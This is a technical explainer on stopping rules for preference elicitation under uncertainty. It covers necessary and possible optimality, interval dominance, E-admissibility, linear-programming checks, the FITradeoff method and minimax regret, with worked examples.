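The paper's definition of interval dominance also needs a small correction. As printed, it compares an act's lowest expected utility with the highest expected utility of every act in the set, including the act itself. An act could therefore satisfy the definition only if its own lowest and highest values were equal, meaning that the analyst knows its expected utility exactly.

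In the example with eight consequences, full elicitation with δ = 0.01 placed X1's whole range above its rival's. X1 would still fail the test as printed, because the test also compares X1 with itself, and X1's lower bound of 0.525 is below its upper bound of 0.615. The comparison must therefore cover only the other acts. The same proof of Proposition 6 works with this correction.

A similar problem remains if the list contains duplicate acts. Two acts with the same consequences in every state have the same range, so neither can be selected unless that range is a single point. The analyst should merge such acts before questioning starts.

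### One set grows while the other shrinks

A necessarily optimal act is best under every compatible utility function. Because the sets of compatible functions are nested, each answer can only remove functions, so a necessarily optimal act stays necessarily optimal as questioning continues, and other acts may join it.

A possibly optimal act needs only one combination of a utility function and a distribution that makes it best. Removing functions can only remove such combinations, so acts can leave this set but never join it. With true answers, the four sets are ordered as follows:

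necessarily optimal under S ⊆ necessarily optimal under T ⊆ possibly optimal under T ⊆ possibly optimal under S.

At any step, the analyst can recommend an act from the smallest set and discard all acts outside the largest set. Further questions matter only for acts that are in the largest set but not the smallest.

If only one act is possibly optimal, it is also necessarily optimal. With finitely many acts, every combination of a utility function and a distribution has at least one best act, and that act is possibly optimal by definition. So if X is the only possibly optimal act, it is best under every combination.

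The converse fails because acts can tie, as they did for the walker who owned only two umbrellas and could not rule out a zero chance of rain. A procedure that waited until only one act was possibly optimal would keep asking questions after the decision was settled.

*Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* describes two sets that avoid this problem. One contains the undominated options. An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every preference model that fits the answers and strictly better in at least one, as the sound umbrella is compared with the leaky one. The other set contains the "maximally possibly optimal" options, which are the possibly optimal options for which no rival is best in all the same models and in some others. The leaky umbrella is best only if there is no chance of rain, while the sound one is always best,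 so the leaky one is not in this set either.

If any option is necessarily optimal, both sets contain exactly the necessarily optimal options. To see this for the undominated options, suppose X is necessarily optimal and take any other option Y. X is at least as good as Y in every model, so either the two are equivalent in all models and Y is also necessarily optimal, or X dominates Y.

### E-admissibility and maximality

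Decision theorists who work with credal sets have older names for several of these ideas. An act is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. When there is a single known utility function, this is the same as possible optimality. Maximality is a more lenient criterion, since an act fails it only if a single rival has higher expected utility under every distribution.

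*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules on a coin toss in which the probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. The six options have payoffs measured in utility.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
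| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

The two rules give different results for option 5. Option 2 is better than option 5 if the probability of heads is below about 41 per cent, and option 3 is better than option 5 if it is above 35 per cent. At least one of them is therefore better than option 5 at any probability, so option 5 is not E-admissible. But neither is better at every probability, so option 5 is maximal.

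The same gap cannot arise for necessary optimality. An act is best under every distribution exactly when it is at least as good as each rival under every distribution, so the analyst can compare it with one rival at a time. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) states the related fact that, for any two options a and b, either a is necessarily at least as good as b, or b is possibly at least as good as a. Therefore, if an act is not necessarily optimal, a specific rival could still be at least as good.

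Troffaes's list also includes interval dominance, which rules out an act only if its whole range lies below the range of some rival. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) uses the name in the same way. Jansen and colleagues use it for a different choice function, which selects nothing until the ranges separate.

Suppose new evidence narrows the probability of heads to between 45 and 60 per cent. Option 3 is then worth at least 2.45, and every other option is worth at most 2.40. The next table shows the choice sets before and after this evidence. It includes two rules that compare only one end of each range. Maximin picks the option with the highest worst case, and maximax picks the one with the highest best case.

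| Rule | Heads 28–70% | Heads 45–60% |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary optimality | none | 3 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Interval dominance (Troffaes) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Maximin | 5 | 3 |
| Maximax | 2 | 3 |

Troffaes points out that, as the credal set shrinks, the sets of options allowed by E-admissibility, maximality and Troffaes's interval dominance can only lose options. The unknown there is a probability, but the same logic applies when answers rule out utility functions. A rival that was better under every remaining function is still better when fewer remain.

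All three rules follow the weak reading of choice sets, so a non-empty set is not enough reason to stop eliciting preferences. Every E-admissible act is maximal, and every maximal act passes Troffaes's interval dominance. If any of the three sets contains only one act, that act is therefore the only E-admissible one, so it is necessarily optimal and the analyst can stop.

When both the utilities and the probabilities are uncertain, some notions of optimality fall between possible and necessary. The 2018 paper by Jansen and colleagues defines four notions, which differ in whether an act must be best under every utility function or at least one, and under every distribution or at least one. With nested sets of utility functions and a fixed credal set, the four notions behave as follows.

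| The act is best under | With further true answers, the set can only |
|---|---|
| every utility function and every distribution | grow |
| every utility function, for one particular distribution | grow |
| one particular utility function, for every distribution | shrink |
| one utility function together with one distribution | shrink |

Later answers also cannot overturn the result of the test in the second row, but this test gives the decision maker less assurance. Suppose the chance of rain is between 30 and 70 per cent and v is above 0.5. The sound umbrella passes because it is best for all these values of v if the chance of rain is 60 per cent. But if the chance of rain is 30 per cent and v is 0.6, going without an umbrella is better, at 0.7 against 0.6. Whether the umbrella passes therefore depends on a favourable choice of distribution.

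### A rule whose early choice can be overturned

An act that maximin picks on partial preferences may not be optimal under the full ones, so maximin lacks the property established in Proposition 6. Let the worst consequence have utility 0 and the best have utility 1. Suppose act X yields the best consequence with probability 0.4 and the worst otherwise, so its expected utility is exactly 0.4. Act Y yields the same intermediate consequence in every state, and the answers so far put its utility between 0.2 and 0.9. Maximin picks X, because X's worst case is 0.4 and Y's is 0.2. If further answers show that Y's utility is 0.8, maximin switches to Y.

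All the answers in this example are true and the sets of compatible functions are nested, so nesting alone does not guarantee that the chosen act stays optimal. As the set shrinks, an act's worst-case value cannot fall, but some acts' values rise more than others. Here Y's rose by 0.6 and X's stayed the same. In the coin example, maximin likewise moves from option 5 to option 3 when the credal set shrinks.

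Neither pointwise dominance nor interval dominance would have selected X at the start, because X is worse than Y if Y is worth more than 0.4, and Y could be worth as much as 0.9. Both choice functions return an empty set, so the questioning continues.

Maximin always returns an act if the list of acts is finite. Troffaes notes that it usually selects a single act even when nothing is known about the probabilities. If an analyst used it in the loop instead of pointwise dominance, the loop would stop before the first question.

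X, the early maximin choice, was worth at least 0.4 when the analyst picked it, and no later answer can lower that minimum. Later answers can still show that another act is better, and in this example the person could have lost up to 0.5 by stopping with X. The minimax regret criterion is based on that possible loss.

A maximin choice will remain optimal under the full preferences if interval dominance also selects it, meaning that its lowest possible value is at least as high as every rival's highest. Any act that interval dominance selects is also a maximin choice, because its lowest value is at least as high as every rival's lowest.

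### What the guarantee does not cover

By Proposition 6, if the test succeeds, the act is optimal under the full preferences. If it fails, there may be an optimal act that the answers are not yet enough to identify, or there may be none, as for the walker who faces a 30 per cent chance of rain.

With time elicitation, the test must succeed by the end if the true choice set contains an act, because asking about every pair recovers the whole preference system. With label elicitation, the test may never succeed if there are too few labels. Suppose the decision maker with eight consequences had given every strict preference the same label. The labels would be consistent with the true preferences, so Proposition 6 would still apply, but R2 would contain no comparisons between strict preferences. Since the ranking alone does not determine the choice between X1 and X2, the loop would end with an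 empty choice set, although X1 is optimal under the full preferences.

Some decision makers may want to know all the optimal acts, for instance to choose among them on other grounds. Jansen and colleagues warn that an act outside C(S) may still belong to C(T), so finding the whole choice set may require full elicitation. Under pointwise dominance, this warning applies only before the test first succeeds, because the first non-empty choice set is already complete.

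To see why, suppose X is in the choice set and Y is not. Then X is never worse than Y, and for at least one distribution it is strictly better under some compatible function. Now suppose the two tied for that distribution under another compatible function. Moving this second function slightly away from the first would put Y ahead. A small enough move would still respect all the elicited preferences, since these are either exact equalities or strict inequalities that hold by some margin. Y would then be better than X under a compatible function, which contradicts the choice of X. Y is therefore strictly worse for that distribution under every compatible function, including the true one, and cannot join the choice set later.

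The warning does apply to methods that translate answers into weak inequalities. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 and 1. If the person prefers the first option, the weight on the first criterion is at least 0.5, and only the first option is necessarily optimal. If later answers show that the weight is exactly 0.5, the second option becomes necessarily optimal too. Escamocher and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every set of weights has a unique best option. Later answers can also add an act under interval dominance with a positive δ, if they show that two acts are worth exactly the same.

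The guarantee also assumes that no acts are added to the list. The sound umbrella may be the best of three options, but a light raincoat that gives a very comfortable stroll in dry weather and a comfortable one in rain would be better if there is any chance of dry weather. Removing rivals does not affect the guarantee, because an act that beats all its rivals also beats any subset of them.

The credal set must also not gain any new distributions, though it can lose some. The sound umbrella was necessarily optimal for a forecast of 50 to 70 per cent, and it remains so if a better forecast narrows this to 60 per cent. If the forecast changes to 30 per cent, the earlier result no longer applies, and the analyst has to run the test again.

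Two of the conditions concern the full preferences, so the analyst cannot confirm them when stopping early. One is that the true preference system must be consistent. Suppose someone says they prefer a to b, and the analyst stops and recommends an act that yields a. If the person would also have said that they prefer b to c and c to a, their preferences are inconsistent and the guarantee does not apply.

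The choice of δ raises the same difficulty. After the walker has ranked the three strolls, a granularity of δ = 0.4 is acceptable, because v can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The answer about exchanges then requires the gain from a miserable to a comfortable stroll to exceed the gain from a comfortable to a very comfortable one by at least 0.4. This requires v to be at least 0.7, so no function satisfies both requirements. The largest granularity that fits the walker's full preferences is 1/3. An analyst who stopped after the ranking would not have discovered this conflict, though choosing a small δ makes such a conflict less likely.

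Jansen and colleagues attribute their result mainly to the nesting of the sets of utility functions. They leave to future research stopping rules for choice functions under which an early choice may not remain optimal. Such rules would probably need to depend on the choice function as well as the sets, because the maximin example shows that an early choice can be overturned even when the sets are nested.

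## How is it checked, after each answer, whether an act is already optimal?

The guarantee in Proposition 6 is useful only if the analyst can run the stopping test while the decision maker waits for the next question. A necessarily optimal act has to be best under every compatible utility function, and there are usually infinitely many of these. The analyst can still check them all, because each answer translates into linear equations or inequalities between utilities. Using linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under such constraints, the analyst can determine whether another act does better under any compatible utility function.

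### From answers to constraints

Let each consequence have an unknown utility between 0 and 1. In their 2018 paper, Jansen and colleagues translate the elicited preferences into constraints on these unknowns, using a margin ε:

- If the person is indifferent between a and b, then u(a) = u(b).
- If the person strictly prefers a to b, then u(a) ≥ u(b) + ε.
- If exchanging b for a is exactly as desirable as exchanging d for c, then u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d).
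- If it is strictly more desirable, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) + ε.

The margin ε lets the program avoid strict inequalities, which linear programs cannot handle. The first program maximizes ε. If the maximum is above 0, the solution gives a compatible utility function. If it is 0, the answers contradict one another and no such function exists.

For the walker who has ranked the three strolls and compared the two exchanges, the constraints reduce to v ≥ ε, 1 − v ≥ ε and 2v − 1 ≥ ε. The largest possible ε is 1/3, at v = 2/3. This is also the largest granularity that fits the walker's preferences, so the analyst can use the same program to find which values of δ are available for interval dominance.

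The analyst can leave out any comparison that follows from others. In the example with eight consequences, the preference for a3 over a1 is stronger than the one for a8 over a7, which is stronger than the one for a6 over a5, so comparing the first preference with the third is redundant.

### Searching for a better rival

To test whether an act X is necessarily optimal, the analyst compares it with each rival Y in turn. Suppose for now that the probabilities are known exactly. The program then minimises

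(expected utility of X) − (expected utility of Y)

subject to the constraints above, with ε set to 0. The probabilities are fixed numbers, so this difference is linear in the unknown utilities. If the minimum is negative, the program has found utilities under which Y is better, and X fails the test. If the minimum is 0, then Y is never better. The minimum cannot be positive, because giving every consequence the same utility satisfies all the constraints and makes the two acts equal.

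Setting ε to 0 allows some utility functions that treat a strict preference as a tie, but this doesn't change the result of the check. If Y is better under such a function, it is still better after the analyst mixes in a small enough share of a compatible function, which restores the strict preferences. This requires a compatible function to exist, so the analyst has to run the consistency program first.

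The next table gives the minimum after each answer in the example with eight consequences and four equally likely states.

| Answers so far | Lowest lead of X1 over X2 | Lowest lead of X2 over X1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| a8 over a7, label 2 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| a6 over a5, label 1 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| a3 over a1, label 3 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| a4 over a2, label 2 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

After three answers, X1 can still be worse by 0.25. This happens if a4 has utility 1, a2 has utility 0, and the two consequences in each of the other three pairs have equal utility. The fourth answer rules out this case, so the first column reaches 0 and the loop stops with X1.

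### Why the extreme points are enough

If the probabilities are also vague, the program would have to search over utilities and probabilities together, and expected utility would no longer be linear because it would contain products of unknowns. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by running the program once for each extreme point of the credal set. The extreme points are the distributions that are not mixtures of other distributions in the set. For a forecast that puts the chance of rain between 50 and 70 per cent, they are 50 per cent and 70 per cent.

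For a fixed utility function, the difference between two expected utilities is linear in the probabilities. Every distribution in the credal set is a weighted average of the corners, so the difference under that distribution is the same weighted average of the differences at the corners. If Y is not better at any corner, it is not better under any distribution in the set. For example, the sound umbrella's lead over going without is v − 0.5 at a 50 per cent chance of rain and v − 0.3 at 70 per cent. At 60 per cent it is v − 0.4, halfway between the two. Since the walker's answers put v above 0.5, the sound umbrella is better at both corners, and the analyst needn't check any other forecast.

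The number of corners depends on how the analyst describes the uncertainty. The credal set in the example with eight consequences, which only ranks the four states by probability, has four:

- all the probability on s1
- 1/2 each on s1 and s2
- 1/3 each on s1, s2 and s4
- 1/4 on every state

A credal set has m corners when it comes from a full ranking of m states or from complete ignorance, in which case each corner makes one state certain. But a credal set defined by a lowest probability for every event can have up to m! corners, or 3,628,800 for ten states. Jansen and colleagues therefore recommend the method when the number of corners is moderate and a formula lists them.

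The same argument works for interval dominance. The analyst fixes the two ends of the utility scale, replaces ε with the chosen δ, and minimises and maximises each act's expected utility at every corner. The lowest minimum and the highest maximum are the ends of the act's range. The programs for interval dominance are in Proposition 3 of the 2018 paper, and those for pointwise dominance are in Proposition 5. A footnote in the later paper by Jansen and colleagues swaps these two references.

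### The test for possible optimality

An analyst who wants to discard acts during elicitation can also test each act for possible optimality. With a single distribution, this takes one program per act. To test an act X, the analyst keeps the margin ε in the constraints, requires X's expected utility to be at least as high as every rival's, and maximises ε. X is possibly optimal exactly when the maximum ε is above 0.

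If the odds of rain are even, going out without an umbrella is best for the walker when v is at most 0.5. With only the ranking known, the largest ε is 0.5, so this act is possibly optimal. The answer about exchanges adds the constraint 2v − 1 ≥ ε, which reduces the largest ε to 0, so the act is no longer possibly optimal. If the analyst had set ε to 0 from the start, the program would have accepted v = 0.5, where the acts tie, even though the walker has said that v is above 0.5.

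An act can be possibly optimal without being best at any corner of the credal set, so checking the corners is not enough for this test. In Troffaes's coin example, the chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. Option 2 is best at 28 per cent and option 1 at 70 per cent, but at 50 per cent option 3 is worth 2.50 and no other option is worth more than 2.35. When the utilities are known, as they are here, a linear program over the probabilities finds such cases. If the utilities are unknown too, expected utility multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities, so the problem becomes bilinear and harder to solve.

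Jansen and colleagues give a linear program that tests whether a single utility function makes X best under every distribution, which is a stricter property than possible optimality. The program has a separate constraint for each corner of the set of distributions, requiring X to beat the other acts there. An act that passes is possibly optimal, but an act that fails may be too.

The stopping rule doesn't depend on any of this, since it requires only necessary optimality. If the pairwise programs show that Y is never worse than X, the analyst can also discard X without loss.

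### How many programs each step takes

With k acts and T corners, testing one act takes (k − 1)T programs, and testing all of them takes k(k − 1)T. Testing all acts therefore takes two programs per step for the two acts with known probabilities in the table above, and 360 for ten acts and four corners. The consistency program adds one more.

Most of these programs are avoidable. A necessarily optimal act must be best under the utility function that the consistency program has just found. The analyst can therefore compute expected utilities with that function and any one distribution in the credal set, then test only the top-ranked act, or the few that tie for first. With ten acts and four corners, this usually reduces 360 programs to 36.

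The analyst can also reuse earlier results. If the answers are true, an act that is never worse than a rival stays that way, so this pair needs no further test. A failed comparison produces a utility function under which the rival is better. If that function also satisfies the new answer, the comparison would fail again, so the analyst can skip it.

An act that passes has a minimum of exactly 0, but rounding errors can make the computed minimum slightly negative. The software has to treat such values as 0.

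### Several criteria with unknown weights

In many decisions, the consequences are certain but the options differ on several criteria. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* extends preference systems to options with several targets, some of which provide only a ranking, and again compares the options by linear optimisation. A more common approach is the additive model, in which an option's value is the weighted average of its scores, as in the choice between three houses to rent. Here the scores are known and lie between 0 and 1. The weights are unknown, but they are at least 0 and add up to 1, so mathematically they behave like probabilities, with criteria in place of states.

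A criterion's weight measures the value of moving from its worst level to its best, not simply how important the criterion is. A house-hunter may care a lot about rent, but if all the houses rent for nearly the same amount, rent should have a small weight.

The traditional trade-off procedure, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described in 1976, finds the weights through exact points of indifference. The person has to state, for instance, precisely what improvement on the first criterion would be worth the full range of the second. Behavioural studies found that people often contradict themselves when they answer such questions. De Almeida and colleagues (2016), in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models*, introduced the Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff method, or FITradeoff, which keeps the structure of the procedure but asks only which of two consequences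 is better. It works as follows:

1. The person ranks the weights, which gives k1 > k2 > … > km.
2. The software describes two imaginary consequences. Consequence A has an intermediate level of criterion j and the worst level of everything else. Consequence B has the best level of the next criterion, j + 1, and the worst level of everything else.
3. The person says which is better. If the intermediate level has score x, a preference for A means that x·kj > kj+1, and a preference for B means that x·kj < kj+1.
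4. For each remaining option, a linear program looks for weights that satisfy all the answers and make the option at least as good as every other. If there are none, the software removes the option.
5. If one option remains, the software recommends it. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with another question.

The options that survive step 4 are the possibly optimal ones, which the FITradeoff literature calls "potentially optimal". The method is designed to elicit complete information, but according to the 2016 paper it stops with partial information when it finds a unique solution or when the person cannot answer any more questions. The person can also stop early if they are satisfied with the remaining options.

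De Almeida, Frej and colleagues (2023), in *A Summary on FITradeoff Method with Methodological and Practical Developments*, describe a later addition that lets the person look at a chart of the remaining options at any point and say that one is better than another, or pick out the worst. This judgement adds another linear inequality on the weights. If it contradicts an earlier answer, the software prompts the person to choose which of the two to withdraw.

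In one reviewed application, a food company chose among five suppliers on seven criteria. Two trade-off questions were enough to identify the optimal supplier, which did not offer the best price. *Pyfitradeoff*, a free Python library available on PyPI, implements the method and stops as soon as it identifies a unique optimal option.

### Three options and two answers

Suppose that there are two criteria and three options. P scores (0.9, 0.2), Q scores (0.6, 0.6) and R scores (0.1, 0.9). If the first criterion has weight w, the second has weight 1 − w, and the values are:

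- P: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- Q: 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6
- R: 0.1w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.8w

P is better than Q if w is above 0.571, and R is better than Q if w is below 0.375. Q is best in between. Before the first question, all three are possibly optimal.

The person first says that the first criterion weighs more, so w is above 0.5. R would need w to be at most 0.375, so the program for R now has no solution and the software removes R.

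The next question compares 0.7 of the first criterion's range with the whole range of the second. The person prefers the former, so 0.7w > 1 − w, and w is therefore above 0.588. Q can be optimal only if w is at most 0.571, so the software removes Q as well and recommends P.

| Information | Range of w | Possibly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | P, Q, R |
| first criterion weighs more | 0.5 to 1 | P, Q |
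| 0.7 of the first range preferred to all of the second | 0.588 to 1 | P |

The weight is still known only to lie between 0.588 and 1. If it is really 0.7, the traditional procedure would continue until it found that the person is indifferent at about 0.43 of the first criterion's range, although none of the answers along the way could change the recommendation. *Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* counts the questions that FITradeoff asks in simulated problems of different sizes.

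If the person had preferred the second criterion's range instead, w would lie between 0.5 and 0.588. P and Q would both still be possibly optimal, so the questioning would continue unless the person would accept the small regret that either choice could bring.

The result can be checked quickly at the two corners of the final range of w, 0.588 and 1. P is worth 0.612 at the first and 0.9 at the second, while Q is worth 0.6 at both and R is worth less than Q at both, so P is necessarily optimal. After the first answer alone, the corners were 0.5 and 1. Q was best at 0.5 and P at 1, so neither was necessarily optimal.

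### Ties and margins

FITradeoff stops only when a single option is possibly optimal, so ties can delay it. For example, a fourth option, S, with scores (0.75, 0.4) would be halfway between P and Q, so its value would always be the average of theirs. S would therefore be possibly optimal, but only at the weight where P and Q have equal value, where all three tie.

*Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors* (Toffano and Wilson, 2022) studies a set that leaves out options like S. It contains the possibly strictly optimal options, which are those that beat all others for at least one permitted set of weights. If the model is linear, the permitted weights form a convex set and no two options are equivalent throughout it, these options form the smallest subset that contains a best option for every permitted set of weights. To test whether an option belongs, the program finds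 the largest margin by which it can beat every rival under a single permitted set of weights. For S this margin is 0, so the analyst can drop it.

The constraints that encode the answers also need a margin, because the answers express strict preferences. In the 2023 program, a preference for consequence B appears as x·kj ≤ kj+1 + ε, but a strict preference requires kj+1 − ε. As printed, the constraint also allows weights that slightly contradict the answer, which can keep an option on the list longer than necessary but cannot remove the best one.

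The constraint for a preference for A has the correct sign, but it excludes the true weights if the person prefers A by less than ε. The software should therefore use a very small ε, or maximise ε as Jansen and colleagues do.

### Long lists and portfolios

The check works the same way for a long list of options but takes longer. FITradeoff runs one program per remaining option, so 70 options need at most 70 programs per step. Ranking all 70 would require comparing every pair in both directions, which takes up to 4,830 programs.

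Escamocher and colleagues remove options that are not possibly optimal before the first question. They then replace the continuous set of weights with a random sample, so the software only has to find the best option for each sampled set of weights. This is faster, but the sample can miss a small region. After the first answer in the example above, Q is best for one seventh of the remaining range of w. Ten weights drawn uniformly from that range would all miss the part where Q is best about 21 per cent of the time, and the software would then recommend P too early. With a hundred weights, the risk is negligible.

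The check becomes much harder when each option is a combination of smaller choices. For example, an organisation deciding which of 30 projects to fund has more than a billion possible portfolios. Tervonen, Liesiö and Salo (2017) describe how statements about trade-offs restrict the weights and so affect which portfolios are potentially optimal. The constraints are the same as before, but there may be too many competing portfolios to list.

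De Almeida and colleagues report two ways of applying FITradeoff to portfolios. One generates every portfolio before the questioning starts, which takes a great deal of computation, and then tests them like any other options. The other ranks the projects by value per unit of cost and funds them in that order until the budget runs out. This avoids generating every portfolio but can miss the best one. For example, with a budget of 10, one project might cost 6 and be worth 0.7, while two others cost 5 each and are worth 0.5 each. The first project has the highest ratio, but funding it leaves too little money for either of the others. The resulting portfolio is worth 0.7, whereas the other two projects together are worth 1.

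When a portfolio's value is the sum of its items' values, a particular portfolio is necessarily optimal if it is the best affordable one at every corner of the permitted weights. The analyst can therefore check it by solving one portfolio problem per corner, each with known weights. These problems can be hard, but specialised software solves many of them without listing every combination. In voting, where the unknowns are the missing parts of people's rankings, some versions of the check are computationally hard for other reasons.

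### Non-linear models

Linear programming can handle some models that are non-linear in the scores, because it requires an option's value to be linear only in the unknown parameters. An ordered weighted average, for example, gives one weight to an option's lowest score and another to its highest, whichever criteria they come from. If w is now the weight of the lower score, P is worth 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w), which is linear in w.

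Toffano and Wilson point out that the same holds for Choquet integrals, which let criteria reinforce or replace one another. The program is larger, though, because a Choquet integral needs a parameter for each group of criteria.

Ha and Haddawy's multilinear utility functions are also linear in their coefficients once the analyst knows each attribute's sub-utility. But these functions can decrease as an attribute improves, so Ha and Haddawy were unsure whether they could use techniques from multi-criteria research, which usually assumes that a higher score never makes an option worse.

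Linear programming cannot be used when unknowns are multiplied together, for instance when neither the sub-utilities nor the coefficients of a multilinear function are known. General methods for such problems can return a solution that is only better than those near it. If a test for necessary optimality therefore overlooks a utility function under which a rival is better, the act passes and the questioning stops too soon. The analyst needs a method that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the act's minimum advantage in utility over any rival, and can stop safely only when that bound is not negative.

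## Can questioning stop when no act is yet certain to be best?

Suppose the check shows that a rival could be better than the analyst's preferred act, but by no more than 0.01 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The preferred act may not be optimal, so the exact stopping rule requires another question. But the person would lose at most 0.01 by stopping now, and many people would accept that to avoid more questions. Minimax regret turns this idea into a stopping rule. The analyst calculates the most the person could lose by choosing each act, recommends the act with the smallest maximum loss, and stops when that loss is small enough.

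### The most that an act could lose

The definition of minimax regret has three steps:

1. The pairwise regret of an act X against a rival Y is the most by which Y could be better: PR(X, Y) = max over u of [EU(Y, u) − EU(X, u)].
2. The maximum regret of X is its largest pairwise regret: MR(X) = max over Y of PR(X, Y).
3. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any available act achieves: MMR = min over X of MR(X).

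Here EU(X, u) is the expected utility of X under the utility function u, and u ranges over all compatible functions. If the probabilities are vague, the maximum in step 1 also covers every distribution in the credal set.

The linear programs that test for necessary optimality already calculate pairwise regret, with the sign reversed. In the example with eight consequences, the lowest lead of X1 over X2 rose from −1 to 0 in steps of 0.25, so the maximum regret of X1 fell from 1 to 0 in the same steps. X2's maximum regret was never lower, so X1's was also the minimax regret after each answer. Someone willing to risk a loss of 0.25 could have stopped after three answers instead of four.

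An act's maximum regret is never negative, because its pairwise regret against itself is 0. It is 0 exactly when no rival is better under any compatible utility function and any distribution in the credal set, which is the definition of a necessarily optimal act. With finitely many acts, some act achieves the minimum in step 3, so minimax regret is 0 exactly when at least one act is necessarily optimal.

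The exact stopping rule thus amounts to asking questions until minimax regret is 0. The analyst can relax the rule by setting a tolerance τ above 0 and stopping once minimax regret is at most τ. When the sets of compatible functions are nested, each true answer can only remove functions from the set over which step 1 takes the maximum, so an act's maximum regret never rises. An act that could lose at most τ when the questioning stops will therefore lose at most τ under the full preferences.

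A tolerance also helps when there are no more questions to ask. For the walker who faces a 30 per cent chance of rain, going without an umbrella is worth 0.7 and taking the sound umbrella is worth v, which could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The walker can take the sound umbrella knowing that it is at most 0.2 worse than going without, whereas going without could be up to 0.3 worse than taking it.

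### A recommendation that changes

In the choice between options P, Q and R, the first criterion has an unknown weight w, and the options are worth 0.2 + 0.7w, 0.6 and 0.9 − 0.8w respectively. An option's loss is the best available value minus its own value. The best available value is the highest of three straight lines, so subtracting the option's own line leaves a convex function, which is greatest at one end of the range of w. The analyst therefore only needs to compare the options at the two ends. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, P could lose at most 0.7 (to R at w = 0), Q could lose at most 0.3 (to R at w = 0 or P at w = 1), and R could lose at most 0.8 (to P at w = 1).

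| Range of w | Maximum regret of P | Maximum regret of Q | Maximum regret of R | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no answers) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Q |
| 0.5 to 1 (one answer) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | P |
| 0.588 to 1 (two answers) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | P |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the analyst would recommend Q without asking anything. With a tolerance of 0.05, the analyst would recommend P after one answer.

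The recommendation changed from Q to P even though the answer was true and the sets were nested. An early choice based on minimax regret can therefore turn out not to be optimal, which cannot happen with pointwise dominance. Minimax regret guarantees only a limit on the loss. If w is 0.7, someone who stopped immediately with Q would lose 0.09, well within the 0.3 that the analyst promised.

The recommendation can change back. If the person had given the opposite answer to the second question, w would lie between 0.5 and 0.588. P could then lose 0.05 and Q only about 0.012, so the analyst would recommend Q again.

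Maximin would have picked Q after the first answer, because Q is always worth 0.6 and P could be worth as little as 0.55. But P is worth 0.55 only if w is 0.5, and Q is then just 0.05 better. If w is 1, Q is 0.3 worse than P. Maximin doesn't account for these differences because it doesn't compare the two options under the same weights.

### From auction bids to combinatorial problems

Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret for decisions in which the probabilities of the states are unknown. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) used it to guide questions about unknown utilities, building on a 2001 paper by Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman. The questions are standard gambles, like those for the comfortable stroll, but the chance l of the best outcome is fixed, and the person says only whether they prefer the certain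 outcome to the gamble. A "yes" means the certain outcome's utility is above l, and a "no" means it is at most l. The software then recalculates minimax regret by solving one linear program for each ordered pair of acts.

One program per pair is impractical when the options are too numerous to list. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, extended the method to products such as rental cars, where rules determine which combinations of features are available. They assume that a product's utility is a sum of parts, each of which depends on only a few features. The software then finds minimax regret as follows:

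1. Start with a few rivals, each paired with a utility function that favours it.
2. Find the product with the smallest maximum regret against these pairs alone.
3. Search all products and compatible utility functions for the pair that gives this product its largest regret.
4. If this regret is higher than the figure from step 2, add the pair and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In random problems with 30 features, the search needed an average of 47 such comparisons out of about 2.8 × 10¹⁶. The software can also stop early if time is short. The figure from step 2 may be too low because it leaves out some rivals, but step 3 gives the product's true maximum regret, so the analyst can safely compare that figure with the tolerance.

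Some problems are hard even when the preferences are fully known, such as finding the best route through 50 cities when each leg is scored on several criteria. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) combines minimax regret with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidates. Each candidate is a set of weights paired with a solution that is best, or nearly best, for those weights. In each round, the software recombines and alters the weights to create new candidates. The person then compares pairs of solutions until minimax regret within the population is no higher than the tolerance. The next round starts from the recommended solution and those most similar to it.

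Benabbou and colleagues tested different tolerances on a knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses from 100 items without exceeding a capacity limit. The next table gives averages over 50 runs with five criteria and a weighted sum. The error is the shortfall from the best possible value.

| Tolerance | Questions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 13.9 | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.44% |
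| 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.57% |

A tolerance of 0.3 cut the number of questions by two thirds and lowered quality by about a tenth of a percentage point. Higher tolerances saved hardly any more questions. Most of the questions in this problem had served to remove the last small possibility of regret.

Even with a tolerance of 0, the error was not zero. RIGA tests regret only against the solutions in the current population, so the test leaves out any better solution that the search never generated. Benabbou and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical performance guarantee.

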